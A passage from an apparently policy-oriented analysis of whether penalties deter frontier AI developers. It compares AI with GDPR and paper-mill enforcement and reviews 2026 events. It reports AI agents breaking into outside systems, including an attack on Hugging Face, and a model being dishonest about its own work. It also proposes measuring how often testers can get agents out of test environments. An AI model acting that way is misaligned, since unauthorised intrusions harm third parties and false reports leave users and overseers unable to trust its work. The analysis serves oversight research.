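Privacy enforcement is a closer comparison because it involves technology companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Lukic, Miller and Skiera, 2024) followed 294 websites for 32 months and counted their trackers, which are software that records what visitors do. Tracking increased overall, but EU websites ended up with about four fewer trackers each than if they had followed the trend elsewhere.

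That result measures the effect of the law rather than of fines under it, for which there is less evidence. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019. Miller (2025) reports in *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* that the number of trackers fell after the fine but then rebounded.

One fine is weak evidence, because many other things happened in early 2019. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024), a study of website usage, examines the same fine. The GDPR's negative effect on usage was largest around that time, but it had already been growing, so the researchers did not attribute the peak to the fine.

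The CNIL later ran a much larger campaign over cookies, small files that can let advertisers follow people between websites. Between 2020 and 2022 it issued 94 orders to comply and eight sanctions totaling €421 million. The CNIL's *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* covers the 1,000 most popular websites in France. The share that placed more than six outside companies' cookies before the visitor made any choice fell from 24 percent in January 2021 to 12 percent in August 2022. This drop is consistent with deterrence, but the CNIL did not compare these websites with similar ones outside its reach, so its new guidance or wider changes in online advertising could also have caused it.

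Several of these effects were temporary. Tracking rebounded after the Google fine, and the mills' response to a fine fell by more than half by the second year. *Does Privacy Regulation Harm Content Providers* (2022), a study of news websites, also found that an initial drop in tracking after the GDPR reversed within months. An authority may therefore have to impose sanctions repeatedly to keep other companies careful.

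### What is different about frontier developers

The paper mills were well suited to deterrence. A manager could see exactly what a fine was for and how to avoid one.

| | US paper mills | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 217 in the study | A handful |
| What the rules require | Pollution below a numerical limit | Mostly general duties and the company's own promises |
| How authorities detect violations | Monthly reports and about one inspection a year | Reports of certain incidents, with no routine inspections in California |
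| How violations usually happen | Through choices about production and maintenance | Often through failures that nobody intended |
| Fines to learn from | Fines from eight authorities | None so far over the 2026 intrusions |

Having few frontier developers is partly an advantage for enforcement. An authority with enough staff could inspect all of them, which OSHA could never do with 8 million workplaces. Developers also hear about every important case against a competitor. But publicizing a case may give them less new information than OSHA's press releases gave managers, who might not have known that inspectors were active nearby.

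The most serious gap is the lack of regular detection. The workplace study shows that frequent inspections are not always necessary, but the employers in that study also faced workers who could demand safer conditions. AI researchers have some of the same power because their skills are scarce. David Robinson, who had led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and criticized the company for fixing problems only once they emerged, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. One resignation will not change the industry, but if a penalty led researchers at several developers to threaten to leave, the penalty could affect those companies much more than its amount suggests.

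Irremediable breaches are rare, so authorities will have few occasions to penalize them. If the effect of a penalty fades within two years and the next penalty comes after five, developers may be undeterred for at least three years. Regular small penalties for poor security or missing safety documents could maintain an authority's reputation for enforcement between these breaches.

### What developers did after July 2026

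Developers did change their conduct after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of the known changes came while authorities were still asking questions.

| Date (2026) | What developers did | Legal situation |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers | Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement |
| After the attack | Anthropic reviewed old tests and disclosed three intrusions, and Meta disclosed that its systems had also broken in where they should not have | The European Commission later demanded more detail from Anthropic |
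| Mid-September | OpenAI disclosed six incidents under a new reporting framework | The AI Office had sent its first requests in August |
| September 25 | OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most advanced models | California opened its investigation during September |
| September 28 | OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled a release | California served OpenAI with a subpoena in October |

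The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reports the six incidents, and AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) gives the date of the cancellation. California did not sue until November 16. No developer had paid a penalty over the intrusions, so none of these steps can have been a response to one. The prospect of a penalty might have contributed, but so might several other factors.

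Publicity explains OpenAI's disclosures well. The company promised its reporting framework in September, after outside researchers had exposed its agents' use of a German wiki. Publicity explains Anthropic's disclosures less fully, because the company told the European Commission about its intrusions before the public knew. Anthropic may have wanted to announce them before anyone else did, or its staff may have seen the attack on Hugging Face and worried that their own models had done something similar.

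Customers' needs could explain why OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives work to an agent needs to know whether the agent has done it, so the model's dishonesty about its own work was a commercial defect as well as a safety problem. OpenAI might have canceled the release even without government scrutiny.

Developers also expected new legislation. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. On September 14, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for federal regulation. Tom's Hardware reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia later promised the White House that they would "self-police" AI development. A company that discloses incidents voluntarily can argue that strict rules are unnecessary, or gain more influence over what they require. A wish to avoid or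 shape new rules fits the companies' joint promise better than fear of any particular lawsuit does.

Fear of liability is harder to test because it can push a company either to disclose an incident or to hide it. Disclosure gives plaintiffs evidence, but hiding an incident can lead to worse legal trouble, as it did for Uber's former security chief. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies may face for rogue agents, and called Anthropic's proposal to slow down AI development a "distraction". Huang has a financial interest in the question because Nvidia sells most of the chips that developers use. Existing liability did not prevent the intrusions of 2026, although it might have prevented others.

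The timing suggests that publicity and expected legislation prompted the changes more than sanctions did, but it doesn't rule out that the inquiries contributed. Later changes will be even harder to explain because there is now a second lawsuit. A few days before California sued OpenAI, Public Citizen and other nonprofit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*. If Google tightened its testing in December, it could be responding to California's case, the case against itself or neither.

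### The Midas Project's allegations

One set of allegations suggests that the attention did not improve everything. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, says that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following its own safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI published the framework in May and promised in it to assess each new model for four kinds of risk:

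- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control.

The framework says OpenAI will give each model a risk tier from one to three in every category, and the tier determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. But the company published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control.

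OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. A court might accept that the older assessments were enough for some of the categories, but this argument is weak for loss of control if the older framework does not cover it. OpenAI could also have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, in which case the dispute would be about what it had promised to publish.

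OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra several weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, when losing control of its agents had become its most public problem. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI still left out the assessment it had promised for that danger. Scrutiny apparently led the company to disclose more incidents but not to follow its own framework more closely.

California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 since the law took effect in January. Bonta sued OpenAI under older laws two months after the allegations became public, IBTimes UK reports. His office may still be investigating the missing tiers, or it may have decided that the possible penalty was not worth the work. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million if it counted each of the four missing assessments at each release.

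SB 53 may have an effect even though nobody has been penalized under it. OpenAI published its framework without having been fined, and without that document the Midas Project would have had no promise to check. But the allegation is unusually easy to investigate, because anyone can look for the tiers in OpenAI's published reports. If the state neither penalizes the company nor explains why the omission is lawful, other developers may lower their estimate of the chance of punishment in Becker's condition and conclude that they can ignore parts of their frameworks too.

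### Effects in the wrong direction

Simpson and colleagues found in their review that some of the averages pointed toward more offending after an intervention. They suggested that strict enforcement might make some companies defiant, but said this was speculation. A sanction could make things worse among AI developers in more ordinary ways than defiance.

The first is less disclosure. Researchers who studied the GDPR found that American firms subject to it became less likely to report a data breach once enforcement began. One of them, Fabio Motoki of the University of East Anglia, told Power Systems Design that the drop seemed to come from fewer breaches by hackers and malware, perhaps because companies had invested in security. That is plausible, but reports could also fall because companies looked less carefully for breaches or disclosed fewer of those they found. These explanations are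 harder to tell apart for AI incidents because the developer is often the only party that knows its agent was responsible.

A developer can also find fewer incidents by testing less. Anthropic found three intrusions in more than 140,000 test runs, or about two per 100,000. At the same rate, a developer that ran only 14,000 tests would most likely find none and could truthfully report a perfect record. Its model might then break into other systems after release, when many more people would be using it.

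Penalties could also lead developers to promise less. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If California penalized OpenAI for failing to follow the risk tiers in its framework, another developer could leave risk tiers out of its own. A legislature could prevent this by requiring certain assessments from every developer, so that an honest company with a detailed framework would not face more legal risk than one with a vague one.

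Strict enforcement might also drive companies away. Shimshack and Ward cite research showing that firms placed less of their production in states with tougher environmental rules, and a software team is much easier to move than a paper mill. But a developer that moved would still be subject to the laws of places where it wants customers. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU, and California can sue an out-of-state company that misleads Californians. A developer could more easily move its testing, which would make it harder for a state to argue that unsafe tests endangered its residents.

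The threat of leaving could influence an authority even if no company leaves. Investment in AI helped California turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times. That gives the state a financial reason to penalize the largest developers lightly. The state still sued OpenAI, but the money could affect how large a penalty it accepts in a settlement.

Developers may treat penalties as a cost of doing business. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *Are data protection fines effective?*, Ireland's data protection regulator had fined large technology companies more than €4 billion since May 2018, but they had paid only €20 million, or 0.5 percent. Appeals can delay payment for years. The delay is fair to a company with a good defense, but other companies see large fines that remain almost entirely unpaid. An authority could reduce this problem by seeking interest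 on unpaid fines, or an early court order that changes the company's conduct during the appeal.

### A procedure for judging deterrence

In a concept paper on measuring the GDPR's economic impact, the CNIL (2025) gives three conditions for a valid evaluation: the policy has had time to take full effect, researchers have a realistic picture of what would have happened without it, and the evaluators are independent. For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. In *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, Garrett Johnson (2022) also lists finding a suitable comparison group among the main challenges in studying the GDPR.

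Suppose a court penalizes OpenAI in 2028 for testing its agents unsafely. Researchers could judge the effect on other developers as follows.

1. **Record what developers do beforehand.** Start at least a year before the ruling, and note the dates of the lawsuit, important hearings, new laws and major incidents. Otherwise, researchers may credit the ruling with changes that began earlier.
2. **Choose measures that a company cannot improve by staying silent.** These could include the number of intrusions that outsiders discover, the days between discovering an incident and reporting it, and the results of independent security tests. Count intrusions per 100,000 test runs, so that a company does not look safer just because it tests less.
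3. **Compare developers that the court could penalize with those it could not.** Similar foreign developers with little business in California might serve as a comparison group. They may also become more careful after hearing about the case, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.
4. **Compare different kinds of conduct within each developer.** If a penalty for unsafe testing works, testing should improve more than, say, the handling of copyrighted training data. This comparison is useful because every large developer will hear about the ruling.
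5. **Continue for at least two years after the ruling.** A shorter study could mistake a temporary reaction for a lasting one.
6. **State in advance which results would count against deterrence.** Researchers who choose their criteria afterward can almost always find something that improved.

An independent institute should study whether penalties change what other developers do, because the attorney general who won the case would want to show that it succeeded, and the developers would want to show that they had already been careful. The institute would need confidential records, which a court could require OpenAI to provide as part of its order. Access to other developers' records would require legislation or voluntary agreements.

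Several results could look like deterrence at first.

| What happens after the penalty | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Outsiders discover fewer intrusions, while developers test and report as much as before | The penalty may have deterred unsafe testing |
| Developers report fewer incidents, but outsiders discover as many as before | Developers are hiding more or searching less |
| Reported incidents and test runs fall by the same proportion | Developers are testing less |
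| Developers that the court could not penalize improve just as much | Better technology, publicity or another common cause, unless the ruling also influenced those developers |
| Testing improves for a year and then returns to its earlier state | The effect was temporary |

The second, third and fourth results would count against the claim that the penalty made developers safer. So would an improvement that began before the lawsuit and continued at the same pace.

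Even a well-designed study may not detect a penalty's effect if it counts only serious incidents, because there are so few. At a rate of 2 percent per month, the 217 paper mills would have had about 50 violations a year, so a drop of two-thirds was easy to see. Suppose that six frontier developers together have three serious incidents in an average year, and a penalty reduces this to one. Without the penalty, there would be about a 20 percent chance of one incident or none in a given year. The chance of three or fewer over three years would be only about 2 percent, but by then the penalty's effect might have faded and the technology would have changed.

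Researchers should measure precautions as well as incidents. They could hire independent testers to make 100 attempts to get an agent out of each developer's test environment before the ruling, and another 100 a year after it. If the number of successful attempts at one developer fell from 20 to 7, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance. The testers would have to use equally capable agents and equally difficult methods both times, and keep the planned attempts secret from the developer. The authority would then have evidence a year after the ruling and would not have to wait for another irreversible breach.
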